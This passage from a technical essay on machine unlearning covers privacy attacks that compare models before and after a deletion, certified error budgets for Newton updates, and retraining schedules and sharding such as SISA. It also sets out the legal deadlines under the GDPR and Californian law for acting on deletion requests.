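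*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure what an attacker can learn by comparing a model's predictions before and after a deletion. The attacker has a record and wants to know whether the service has deleted it. To find out, the attacker trains imitation models on similar data, deletes records from them, and trains a classifier to recognise how the predictions for a deleted record change. The attacker then queries the real model before and after the deletion and gives both predictions to the classifier.

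The attack's score is how often it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data. For a decision tree that did not overfit, an ordinary attack on the original model scored close to 0.5, about the same as guessing. The attack on both models scored 0.89, so the deletion request had exposed a record that was previously well hidden.

Later attacks recover the record itself. For least squares, the Newton step is exact, and anyone with both models can run it backwards:

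H(ŵ₁ − ŵ₀) = gⱼ = (xⱼᵀŵ₀ − yⱼ)xⱼ.

The right-hand side is the deleted record's feature vector times a single number. If the model has an intercept, one feature is always 1, so its entry on the right-hand side equals that number, and dividing by it gives all the other features.

An attacker doesn't usually know H, but can estimate it from public records drawn from the same population, as Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) did in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. They recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions, and recognisable images from classifiers with a fixed first layer. The models were fully retrained after each deletion, so approximation error did not cause the leak. Ordinary attacks on a single ridge regression did little better than guessing whether a record was in the data.

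Language models leak in a similar way. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the texts. Their attacker has both models and knows the first half of a deleted text. To score each possible next word, the attacker takes the new model's log-probability and adds a multiple of the old model's log-probability minus the new model's. This favours words that the deleted texts made more likely. The table gives the share of deleted texts in the MUSE benchmark whose second half the attacker reproduced exactly.

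| Models available to the attacker | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both | 22.4% | 43.8% |

For Llama2-7b, most of the leak comes from the old model, and deletion adds fairly little. For Phi-1.5, which had memorised less, access to both models more than doubles the share leaked.

People whose records are kept are also exposed. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) trained an attack to sort records into deleted, kept and never used. It was right 95.6% of the time for one image classifier, compared with 33% for guessing. They also found that an older attack on a single model recognised 91% of the kept records in the CIFAR-10 image dataset after retraining, up from 80% before. That rise is weaker evidence, because the attack might have labelled more records of every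 kind as training data.

Chen and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the service published only its highest probability. It failed when the service published only the predicted label, smoothed the probabilities, or trained with differential privacy. Fu and colleagues got the best balance of privacy and accuracy from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Hiding the probabilities does not help if the filter runs on people's phones, where anyone can read its parameters.

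Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, the defence that has a proof. It scales the noise to how far the minimum moves rather than to the size of the error. With the message service's constants, this requires twenty times as much noise, even for one release.

In Descent-to-Delete, Neel and colleagues write that the models before and after a deletion are jointly (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. But the noise they add is proportional to the error left after the gradient steps, which shrinks with every extra step. A deletion moves the minimum by the same distance however many steps are taken. With enough steps, the noise is too small to hide that movement, so the claim cannot hold for every setting of their method.

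### Can a service withdraw its old models?

Benarroch and colleagues rule out such comparisons by assuming that the owner withdraws each old model. Whether this assumption holds depends on what users do as well as what the owner does, and adding noise to the new release cannot make it true.

Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker has stored the old filter's answer for Ana's record. Such an attacker can still check on her later. Wu and colleagues note that users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often save earlier versions for fine-tuning. The owner of such a model cannot withdraw it.

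Withdrawal still protects Ana from someone who becomes interested in her only after she has left, if nobody saved the old filter or its answer for her record. If the service cannot rely on this, it can release fewer models. Releasing one model a week instead of one per deletion reduces √T from about 46 to 7. Each comparison then mixes the effects of about forty departures, which makes it harder to single out one person, but Chen and colleagues found that their attack remained effective when several records left together.

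## Error budgets and checks that trigger retraining

Noise added to a released model hides its remaining error only up to a certain size. With chained updates, which correct only for the deleted record, the error can grow at every request until it exceeds that size and the guarantee fails. The service has to retrain before then, and it can decide when by adding up a bound on the error of each update or by measuring the gradient on the remaining data.

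### A budget set by noise in the training loss

Guo and colleagues choose the noise before any request arrives. They add a random linear term to the training objective F and minimise

F(w) + bᵀw,

where b is a vector of p independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. This term belongs to no record and has no curvature, so it does not appear in the chained update, and the service can erase b after training.

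Suppose that after some deletions this objective has the gradient residual u at the current model w. With F now taken over the remaining data, ∇F(w) + b = u, or

∇F(w) + (b − u) = 0.

The model is therefore exactly what retraining would have produced with the noise b − u instead of b. To tell it from a retrained model, an observer has to tell b − u from b, so the level of protection on the scale used earlier is μ = ‖u‖/σ. (The proof treats u as independent of b. This is only approximately true, because the fitted model depends on b.)

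Guo and colleagues prove that the (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as

‖u‖ ≤ σε/c, with c = √(2 log(1.5/δ)).

The right-hand side is the error budget. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is 4.385 and the budget is about 2.28. At that limit μ is 0.228, and an observer guesses correctly 55% of the time.

If each deletion uses 0.002, the budget lasts about 1,140 deletions. At forty departures a week, the message service would retrain after 28 weeks. With the worst-case bound of 0.1 per deletion derived earlier, the same budget would cover only 22 deletions, or about four days.

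Doubling σ or ε doubles the budget, while a stricter δ of 10⁻⁶ reduces it only to 1.88. More noise makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends on the curvature. The message service's objective has a curvature of at least 1,000, so noise with σ = 10 shifts the parameters in any direction with a standard deviation of at most about 0.01. With a tenth of the records, the shift could be ten times as large and each deletion could use ten times as much of the budget.

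### The repeated-removal algorithm

Before the first request, the service computes c and sets a running total β to zero. It also stores X, the matrix whose rows are the records' feature vectors. For each request, which may cover one record or a batch, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It adds up the deleted records' loss gradients at the current model w, with their share of the penalty. Call the sum Δ.
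2. It computes H, the Hessian on the remaining data at w.
3. It removes the deleted records' rows from X.
4. It computes the proposed step d = H⁻¹Δ and adds γ‖X‖‖d‖‖Xd‖ to β.
5. If β is now above σε/c, it retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a new b. Otherwise it replaces w by w + d.

In step 4, γ limits how fast the loss's second derivative changes, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. The product is an upper bound on the new residual, which equals Xᵀ(S̄ − S)Xd. Here S lists each remaining record's second derivative at w, and S̄ lists the values at a point along the step. If every feature vector has length at most 1, no entry can differ between S and S̄ by more than γ‖d‖. Adding the bounds is valid because, as shown earlier, the residuals of chained updates at worst add up.

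The service checks the budget before each update, so it never releases a model whose bound exceeds the budget. After retraining, β has to be reset to zero, or every later request would trigger another retraining. The published pseudo-code omits this reset.

In the one-parameter filter with 800 spam and 200 legitimate messages, deleting a legitimate message gives d a magnitude of 0.005, so the bound is ¼ × 999 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0063. The true residual is 0.0012, about a fifth of the bound. Deleting a spam message adds only 0.0004 to β, so the budget runs out sooner when the deleted records are unusual. The worst-case formula gives no bound for this filter because it divides by λ², and the filter has no penalty (λ = 0).

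The resulting guarantee covers each release separately, not several releases together. All releases between two retrainings share the same noise b, and an observer who knows the remaining data can compute b − u from each of them. Subtracting one of these values from another cancels b and reveals the change in the residual u without noise.

### Early experiments with the budget

Guo and colleagues tested the method in four settings and compared the time for a correction with the time for training.

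| Data | Model | One correction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Linear | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Scene images (LSUN) | Linear, on public image features | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Film reviews (SST) | Linear, on public text features | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Linear, on differentially private features | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

On the scene images, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the classifier supported over 10,000 removals (1% of the million training images) before it needed retraining. At the measured speeds, 10,000 corrections take 80 minutes, while retraining after each removal would take two weeks.

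The noise lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. It has to be there from the start, so the first released model is already less accurate, even if nobody ever asks for deletion. A full training run took only two minutes, so a service that can hold deletion requests until night might prefer to retrain daily and keep the 5.3 points.

On the digits, the bounds computed from the data were far tighter than the worst-case bounds, so the classifier supported correspondingly more removals. A stronger penalty also allowed more removals, but a very strong one reduced accuracy. The true residual was even lower than these bounds, so the algorithm triggers retraining long before the guarantee is at risk.

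### Measuring the gradient

A service can avoid this waste by measuring the gradient. If the objective F has curvature of at least κ in every direction, its gradient grows by at least κ for each unit of distance from the minimum ŵ. More precisely,

(∇F(w) − ∇F(ŵ))ᵀ(w − ŵ) ≥ κ‖w − ŵ‖².

The gradient at ŵ is zero, and the left-hand side is at most ‖∇F(w)‖‖w − ŵ‖. Dividing by the distance and by κ gives the distance bound used earlier:

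‖w − ŵ‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖/κ.

If the gradient's length is at most κτ, the parameter error is therefore at most τ. For the message service, κ is 1,000, so a gradient no longer than 0.1 guarantees an error of at most 0.0001. This bound holds however the service arrived at w, even after 2,000 updates and even if some of them used an inaccurate Hessian.

Shang and colleagues use this as a stopping test. After each deletion, their algorithm takes Newton steps on the remaining data, checking the gradient after each one, until the gradient is short enough or the algorithm reaches its step limit. Their theory sets that limit at one, two or three steps, depending on the chosen guarantee. If the test still fails, a recovery procedure continues with gradient descent until the model passes. Each descent step starts with a trial step size and shrinks it until the objective falls by enough.

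Recovery starts from the current model. Retraining from scratch would not give a better model, because a strongly convex objective has only one minimum and training converges to it from either starting point.

Shang and colleagues tried this on ten simulated datasets of 1,200 records, each with 300 parameters and curvature that differed widely between directions. They deleted 300 records from each, one at a time, under the strictest guarantee, which is pathwise and without hidden state. Of the 3,000 deletions, 14 still failed the test after three Newton steps and needed recovery. These failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees that three steps are enough only with high probability and for sufficiently large datasets. They show why a service should check each update even when a theorem covers the typical case.

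Each check needs the full gradient, which takes about np operations, a small amount compared with forming the Hessian. The gradient can then be reused. If the check fails, the next Newton step needs it. If the check passes and the service keeps a hidden state, subtracting the departing record's gradient from it gives the gradient for the next request. The bound of Guo and colleagues takes nearly as much computation, since computing Xd also takes np operations. Decomposing X in advance avoids this, and the work per request then depends only on p.

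The two kinds of check differ most over a long stream, because a sum of bounds can only rise, even if later errors cancel earlier ones, while a measured gradient falls when the model improves. However, the sum can be computed without the noise b. To measure the residual of an objective that includes b, the service would have to keep b, and anyone who stole b could compute the residual that b is supposed to hide. Shang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding their noise to the finished parameters.

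The gradient test is conservative because it uses the smallest possible curvature, which often comes from the penalty alone, although curvature is higher in most directions. In the earlier simulations of 300 deletions, the final models under the pathwise guarantee were on average about 36 times closer to the retrained model than the test required.

### Approximate inputs in graph models

The budget becomes harder to manage when a deletion also changes the records that remain. This happens in graph models, such as one that classifies scientific papers by their text and citations. The model's input for each paper is an average over the papers it is linked to, so deleting one link changes the inputs for many papers.

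*Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (Yi and Wei, 2024) studied a citation graph with 111 million papers and 1.6 billion links. Recomputing all the inputs took over 6,000 seconds, while training a linear model on them took less than 80 seconds and a Newton correction less than 20, so speeding up the correction would have saved little time. The paper's method, ScaleGUN, updates the inputs only around the deleted links and ignores changes below a threshold. It removed 5,000 random links in 20 seconds, compared with 1.91 hours for retraining.

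The ignored changes leave the inputs slightly wrong, and the noise has to cover this error too. ScaleGUN retrains when

βₜ + aₜ > σε/c,

where βₜ is the sum of the update bounds, as before, and aₜ bounds the effect of the current errors in the inputs. Yi and Wei do not add up the aₜ over time. Each Newton correction accounts for the whole change from the old approximate inputs to the new ones, so only the errors in the current inputs matter.

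On a smaller citation graph, they deleted 100 random links one at a time and varied the threshold.

| Threshold | Accuracy before deletions | Retrainings per 100 deletions | Seconds per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 55.23% | 100 | 3.30 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 57.84% | 100 | 3.60 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 57.84% | 85 | 3.31 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57.84% | 57 | 1.81 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 57.84% | 0 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 10⁻⁷, the model had to be retrained after every deletion, because the errors in the inputs left too little of the budget for even one update. Its accuracy was nevertheless the same as with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, which required no retraining. Test accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model is still within its budget.

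### How many deletions before accuracy fails

An error budget fixes the noise and limits the number of deletions. A service could instead add more noise as more people leave, until the model is no longer accurate enough to use. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) calls this limit on deletions the deletion capacity. It is the largest number m such that a method can unlearn any m of the n records and keep its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible.

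Their method takes one Newton step from the original fit for the whole batch of m records. The error is of order m²/n², and so is the noise needed in each parameter. Over p parameters, this noise has a typical length of √p · m²/n². Keeping that length below a constant allows

m of order n/p^(1/4).

If the service instead trains with differential privacy and ignores the requests, the noise has to hide the records' whole effect, which is of order m/n. This requires √p · m/n to stay below a constant, so m can be at most of order n/√p. With a million records and 10,000 parameters, this limit is 10,000 deletions, compared with 100,000 under the earlier formula, ignoring constants.

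Those constants can be very large. The bound on the expected loss also contains a term 4mL²/(λn), where L is the maximum length of a record's gradient. With the message service's λ of 0.01, 100,000 records and L = 1, this term grows by 0.004 per deletion and exceeds 0.01 after the third. The formulas show how capacity grows with the data and shrinks with the number of parameters, but a service cannot use them to plan its retraining.

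Even exact retraining has a limited capacity, because the deleted records may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people each flip a fair coin, 500 record heads, and the average is used to estimate the chance of heads. If 167 of the people who recorded heads ask for deletion, the average of the remaining flips falls just below 0.4. The squared error then exceeds 0.01, even though the unlearning was perfect. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can have a capacity above a fixed fraction of n. Shang and colleagues compare each release with the retrained model instead of the best possible one, to separate this effect from errors in unlearning.

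The higher capacity of n/p^(1/4) also requires the service to store the Hessian of the original fit, which still reflects the deleted records. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, asked what is possible if the service stores only the model. For convex losses and an allowed excess loss of α, they prove that the capacity is of order

nεα/√(p log(1/δ)),

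and that no method without stored statistics can do better in general. For strongly convex losses, √α replaces α, which raises the capacity tenfold at α = 0.01.

These capacities apply to a single batch, and Sekhari and colleagues left requests that arrive over time to later work. Huang and Canonne give a simple rule for such a sequence, for methods that store only the model and leave it unchanged when a request is empty. If each of k requests meets the guarantee with ε, the final model meets it with kε, provided that the total number of deleted records stays within the method's limit. A service with ε = 0.01 per request and a total budget of 1 therefore has to retrain after 100 requests, by which time δ has grown about 171-fold.

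Qiao and colleagues derived capacity bounds for their method, which stores corrections and handles requests as they arrive. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) relaxes the guarantee instead. Its definition protects deleted records only from an attacker who sees what the system has stored, rather than one who may know all the remaining data. A system that learns from a selected subset of the records then has less to protect, and the paper gives an exact unlearning method for linear classification under this definition.

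### Why the checks fail for neural networks

All these checks rely on convexity. Without it, as shown earlier, a small gradient does not prove that the model is close to the retrained one. The bound on each update also fails, since it relies on a well-behaved inverse Hessian. The argument about noise in the training loss fails too, because it requires each value of b − u to correspond to exactly one model, and a network's objective can have many minima for the same noise.

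Guo and colleagues suggest it might be possible to prove that deletions never move the model away from its current local minimum. Yi and Wei are less hopeful, pointing out that even approximating the best fit of a two-layer network is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance. The survey *SoK* (2026) likewise finds that certified methods built for convex losses scale poorly to deep networks.

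ScaleGUN still runs on a two-layer network. After 5,000 links were deleted from a product graph, the network's accuracy was 74.22%, compared with 74.10% after retraining, and each batch of deletions took 14 seconds instead of 174. These results show that the network stayed useful, but they are no evidence that the deleted links' influence was completely removed.

A service can also limit how much of the network needs correcting. If the lower layers are trained on public data, only the final linear layer needs correcting, and the budget applies to it as before. If the lower layers are trained on private data, Guo and colleagues train them with differential privacy and add the ε from that training to the ε of the final layer's removal guarantee. On the Street View House Numbers dataset, their system, designed for ten removals, reached 71.2% accuracy with a total ε of about 0.1, compared with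 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the loss. They shrink the parameter vector to a length of at most C₀ and then take K training steps on the remaining data. They limit each gradient to a length of C₁ and add noise at every step. Two models that start this process, one trained with the deleted records and one without, are at most 2C₀ apart. Each step of size η can separate them by at most another 2ηC₁, whatever the shape of the loss. The noise therefore only has to hide a known distance, and in the version without a penalty its variance per step is

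9 log(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁ηK)²/(ε²K).

This can shrink as K grows, but the noise from all K steps adds up. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total has a standard deviation of at least ten times C₀ in every parameter. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in practice, which lowers this figure. So much noise would ruin most models, and the service would have to repair them with further training on the remaining data. This training reduces the saving over retraining, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee because it doesn't use the deleted records.

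This method has no error budget to run out. The proof works for any two starting models, so the service can treat all its earlier updates as part of the original training. It then certifies each request against the counterfactual reference described earlier, not the cumulative one. Koloskova and colleagues note that their definition covers sequences of requests if the requests do not depend on earlier releases.

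There is little evidence on how certified methods for neural networks perform over long streams. Benarroch and colleagues report that a 2024 method by Zhang, Dong and colleagues extends Newton updates to deep networks and repeated removals. But it adds noise only to the final model, so it gives no guarantee for each request. Benarroch and colleagues used a convex model for their own test of 100 requests, as did Shang and colleagues for their simulations. Qiao and colleagues deleted records one by one from a small network, but with the very weak guarantee mentioned earlier.

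A service can monitor the gradient of a neural network's loss and treat a sudden rise as a reason to retrain. But retraining may be necessary even when the gradient is small, so the service may have to retrain at fixed intervals instead.

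## Retraining on a schedule or in parts

The simplest way to limit drift is to retrain after every N deletions and make cheap updates in between. Let R be the cost of one retraining, u the cost of one update, and e the largest error that one deletion can add. The mean cost per deletion is then

R/N + u,

and the drift just before each retraining is at most

Ne.

A longer interval between retrainings lowers the retraining cost per deletion, R/N, but raises the worst drift, Ne. Their product is always Re, so halving the worst drift doubles the cost per deletion.

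Suppose that the message service has the times Guo and colleagues measured, 124 seconds for retraining and 0.48 seconds for a chained update, and that each update adds at most 0.0001 to the parameter error. If the service can tolerate an error of 0.01, it can set N to 100. Each deletion then takes 1.72 seconds on average, 1.24 for its share of the retraining and 0.48 for the update. The year's 2,080 requests take about an hour of computing.

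Retraining much less often than once every R/u deletions, here 258, saves little compute. At that interval, retraining and updating use the same amount of compute, so never retraining again would only halve the total, and drift would keep growing.

A fixed interval retrains more often than necessary when e overstates the error. If each update also corrects earlier error, the drift levels off well below Ne, and regular retraining removes a small error that would not have grown. The error also varies by record. In the filter with 800 spam and 200 legitimate messages, deleting a legitimate message leaves a residual of 0.0012, while the average over all messages is about 0.0003. A service that plans for the worst case therefore retrains about four times too often. If it plans for the average and many legitimate senders leave in a row, the error grows four times as fast as planned and retraining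 comes too late. A calendar schedule is riskier still, because thousands of people may leave in the week after a scandal. Where the error can be measured or summed, using it to trigger retraining avoids retraining too often or too late.

### How long a request may wait

A service can also leave the model unchanged between scheduled retrainings and remove all records awaiting deletion at each one. This adds no approximation error. But until the next retraining, the model in use still reflects the data of people who have asked for its deletion, and the law limits how long they can be kept waiting.

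Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" after a valid request. Article 12 gives the organisation at most one month to tell the person what it has done. The organisation can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but must explain the delay within the first month.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives a business 45 days to act on a deletion request, and another 45 if it notifies the person. California's Delete Act covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. The state runs a platform called DROP, where a single request reaches every registered broker. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests from DROP at least every 45 days and delete the data within 45 days of receiving them, so a person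 may wait about 90 days. Because brokers receive these requests in batches, they have little reason to process them one at a time.

With scheduled retraining, the longest wait is the interval plus the training time. If training takes three weeks, a service that wants to finish within 30 days has to start a new run every nine days, so two or three runs are always under way. By contrast, the message service could retrain its filter once a month with only 25 minutes of computing a year. This would eliminate approximation error, while 2,080 one-step updates would take 17 minutes and leave some. Because a month is the outer limit, weekly retraining would be safer, and it would still take less than two hours a year.

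### Do the deadlines apply to trained models?

The deadlines plainly cover stored records, and researchers often assume that they cover models too. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, expect that organisations will have to retrain very frequently to comply. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, write that European and Californian law requires the ability to delete the effect of particular training records. That goes further than the text of the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased and does not mention trained models. Whether the deadlines apply to a model therefore depends largely on whether it contains personal data.

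The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024. Regulators have to decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The Board also said that a regulator can order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. Such an order penalizes the developer's conduct and does not settle what a lawful developer must do for one departing user.

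In February 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, recommended retraining where this is proportionate. It accepts that a developer may retrain periodically to handle several requests together, and it allows other measures, such as filters on the model's output, where retraining would be disproportionate.

Under California's statute, as worded since 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This could describe a language model that recites someone's address, but it fits a spam filter with 50 parameters less well. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' photos, but it did so as part of a settlement over deceptive practices.

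None of these texts specifies how close an updated model must be to a retrained one, or what value of ε would be small enough. In 2022, Mercuri and colleagues wrote that unclear regulation makes it hard to argue for one kind of certificate over another. A service that can retrain within the deadline avoids this uncertainty, so approximate updates matter most to services that cannot.

### One batch or many single deletions

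Batching saves the most work when even a single request requires a lot of it. One example is the system in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), which logs every step of a language model's further training and saves checkpoints along the way. To delete records, it returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats the run from there, leaving their places blank. For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run with the same blanks.

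If m deleted records lie at random positions in one pass over the data, the earliest of them comes on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through. The system then has to repeat about

m/(m + 1)

of the training, which is half for one record and 95% for twenty. Twenty requests handled one at a time would therefore take about ten full training runs, and the same twenty in one batch slightly less than one. By then the checkpoints hardly help. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the records from the largest model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

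Approximate updates are less predictable, since one large Newton step can leave more error than many small ones. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, 2023) studied networks that answer database queries approximately or estimate how many rows a query will return. They deleted a tenth of a table, either all at once or in five successive parts, with each update starting from the previous result.

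The errors did not build up for three of the methods. The first, fine-tuning, trains the network further on the remaining rows. The second combines fine-tuning with steps that raise the loss on the deleted rows. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on the remaining rows and disagree with it on the deleted ones. Errors built up when the update only raised the loss on the deleted rows. This matches the pattern in convex models, where updates that use the remaining data keep correcting earlier error.

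Splitting the deletions into five batches instead of one made hardly any difference on a census table. On a table of forest data, some methods, including full retraining, gave better answers to approximate queries when the deletions came in a single batch. Some of this difference may be chance, because full retraining keeps nothing from earlier steps and batching should not affect its final model.

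Five steps is also a short stream. Accurate answers are also weak evidence that a model has forgotten the deleted data. In estimating row counts on the census table, fine-tuning had about 40% less error than exact retraining, while the original model, which was never updated, had about the same error as retraining. Fine-tuning was probably more accurate because it trained the network for longer, which has little to do with forgetting.

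The timings are a better reason for batching. Fine-tuning was 11 to 17 times as fast as retraining for approximate queries, but only about twice as fast for estimating row counts. If each of five small updates took as long as one large one, all five would take about two and a half times as long as retraining once for row counts.

### Retraining one shard at a time

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a design by Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for exact retraining by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. The service divides the records at random into S shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. It predicts by majority vote of the S models. When a record is deleted, the service retrains only the model for that record's shard.

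With n records, this means training on about n/S of them. The CleverHans blog post *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020) gives the example of a million records split into ten shards, where one deletion requires training on 99,999 records instead of 999,999.

Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The service divides each shard into q slices and trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on up to all q, saving the parameters after each stage. To delete a record in slice r, it retrains from the parameters saved just before slice r was added. Those parameters never depended on the record, and the new run overwrites all the later ones. The saved parameters therefore contain no information from deleted data, unlike the stored original fit that restarted Newton updates need.

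The saving is modest because the later stages use the most data and nearly always have to be repeated. Stage i trains on i slices, so with equally many passes per stage its cost is proportional to i. The service repeats stage i whenever the record lies in one of the first i slices, which has probability i/q. The expected share of the work is therefore

(1² + 2² + … + q²)/q ÷ (1 + 2 + … + q) = 2/3 + 1/(3q).

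Ten slices bring it down to 70%, and no number of slices can bring it below two thirds.

Sharding loses its advantage when several requests arrive together. A batch of m requests misses a given shard with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵐ, so the expected number of records to retrain on is

n(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵐ) − m.

With 20 shards, one week's 40 requests affect 17.4 shards on average, which hold 87% of the data. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, batching is useful only up to about three requests per shard, at which point 95% of the shards need retraining.

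The table compares the message service's options over a year, using the speeds above and assuming that training time is proportional to the number of records.

| Method | Longest wait before training starts | Computing per year | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining after each request | none | 72 hours | none |
| SISA with 20 shards, after each request | none | 3.6 hours | none |
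| One-step updates, retraining every 100 deletions | none | 1 hour | up to 0.01 |
| Full retraining each week | a week | 1.8 hours | none |
| SISA with 20 shards, each week | a week | 1.6 hours | none |
| Full retraining each month | a month | 25 minutes | none |

SISA is useful mainly to a service that has to act on each request immediately. If requests can wait a week, it saves about a tenth of the computing. If they can wait a month, it saves nothing, because by then every shard has data to delete.

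Bourtoule and colleagues expect far fewer requests than this, about one per million records. They base that estimate on a study of right-to-be-forgotten requests to Google, which were requests to remove search results and so are a poor guide to how many customers leave a service and ask for deletion.

A service that can predict who will request deletion can group those people in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose users had different deletion rates, this reduced the number of records to retrain on, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping people this way may make predictions less fair. If a model treats one population badly, its members may be the most likely to request deletion.

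### What sharding costs in accuracy and storage

Each SISA model is trained on less data than a single model would be, and voting only partly makes up for this. On simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points once there were more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of image, the correct label was among the model's top five predictions 92.9% of the time with ordinary training and about 16 points less often with SISA. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the gap to about 12 points. Starting from a network already trained on a related task can also keep the loss of accuracy small. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images in 100 classes, using ten shards lowered the accuracy of the top prediction by about four points.

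Kurmanji and colleagues also tried SISA with five shards on the census table. When estimating row counts, it retrained about eight times as fast as a single model, but its error was nearly three times as large. Some of the speedup came from using smaller networks for SISA and from sorting the table so that the deleted rows fell into few shards. A service whose users leave at random cannot sort its data this way.

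The service also has to store a set of parameters for every slice of every shard, so 20 shards with ten slices each require 200 saved copies of the model. Each prediction requires running all 20 final models.

### Subtracting most records and rebuilding for a few

Tavory and colleagues, at Meta, avoid retraining for nearly every request by storing most of the data's influence as sums. They train a small base model on a random 0.5% of the records and then freeze it. A fixed rule sorts all the records into cells of similar inputs, and each cell stores the number of its records and the sum of the base model's errors on them. To make a prediction, the system takes the base model's answer and adds a correction from the average errors in the matching cells. (It uses several layers of cells and also stores how they overlap, so that it can recompute the averages exactly.)

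Deleting a record then means subtracting it from a few sums, as in Cao and Yang's original method. The system has to rebuild everything only if the record was among the 0.5%. With R for the cost of a rebuild and u for the cost of a subtraction, the mean cost per deletion is about

R/200 + u.

This is the formula for retraining every 200 deletions, but without drift between retrainings. On a dataset of 1.4 million online comments, a deletion took 0.2 seconds on average, including rebuilds, compared with 109 seconds for SISA with five shards. The sums took up at most 51 megabytes on any dataset.

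On 11 of 15 datasets, the method's accuracy was no more than two points below SISA's. But these results come from a version that deletes only a record's label. The rule that sorts records into cells was fitted to all the inputs, so traces of a deleted record's input remain. This might suit someone who retracts a survey answer, but not a user who wants their messages deleted. Another version also removes the input, by fitting the rule to the 0.5% alone, but is less accurate. Even the label-only version was 15.6 points behind SISA on ImageNet, because cells of similar images often mix several of the 1,000 classes.

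### Keeping the old model when it could have come from the new data

Ullah and Arora (2023), in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, use random noise to make most retraining unnecessary. They call training ρ-stable if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any event involving the trained output differs by at most ρ. The largest such difference is called the total variation distance. When ρ is small, a model trained with Ana's record could nearly always have come from training without it, so the service can usually keep the model after deleting the record.

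Suppose the service released a noisy sum of 57, where the true sum was 50 and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. Ana's record contributed 1, so the true sum without it is 49. To decide whether to keep the 57, the service divides the probability density of 57 under a bell curve centred at 49 by its density under one centred at 50, which gives 0.93. It keeps the 57 with that probability. If the ratio were above 1, it would always keep the number. Otherwise it replaces the 57 with its mirror image about the midpoint, 49.5, which is 42. Over all the values it might have released, the service keeps the old one 96% of the time, yet the result has exactly the same distribution as a fresh noisy sum without Ana's record.

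Training requires a long series of such sums, each of which affects the next. Ullah and Arora consider methods that go through the records once, in random order, and update the parameters using a running total of gradients. The service stores noisy sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more records in a binary tree, and combines them to get each running total. For example, the total after seven records is the sum of a block of four, a block of two and a single record. With 100,000 records, each one contributes to only about 17 blocks, whereas a deletion could affect thousands of running totals if the service added separate noise to each.

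To delete a record, the service puts the last record of the pass in its place and applies the test to each block that contained the deleted record. If every block passes, the noisy sums and everything computed from them stay the same. If a block fails, the service reflects its sum and repeats the training from that point on.

Each request triggers retraining with probability at most ρ log n, so T requests cause at most on the order of ρT retrainings, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the message service, ρ = 0.001 would mean at most about 35 retrainings a year, again with no drift between them.

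A small ρ requires a lot of noise, however. For smooth convex losses, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at most on the order of

1/√n + √p/(nρ).

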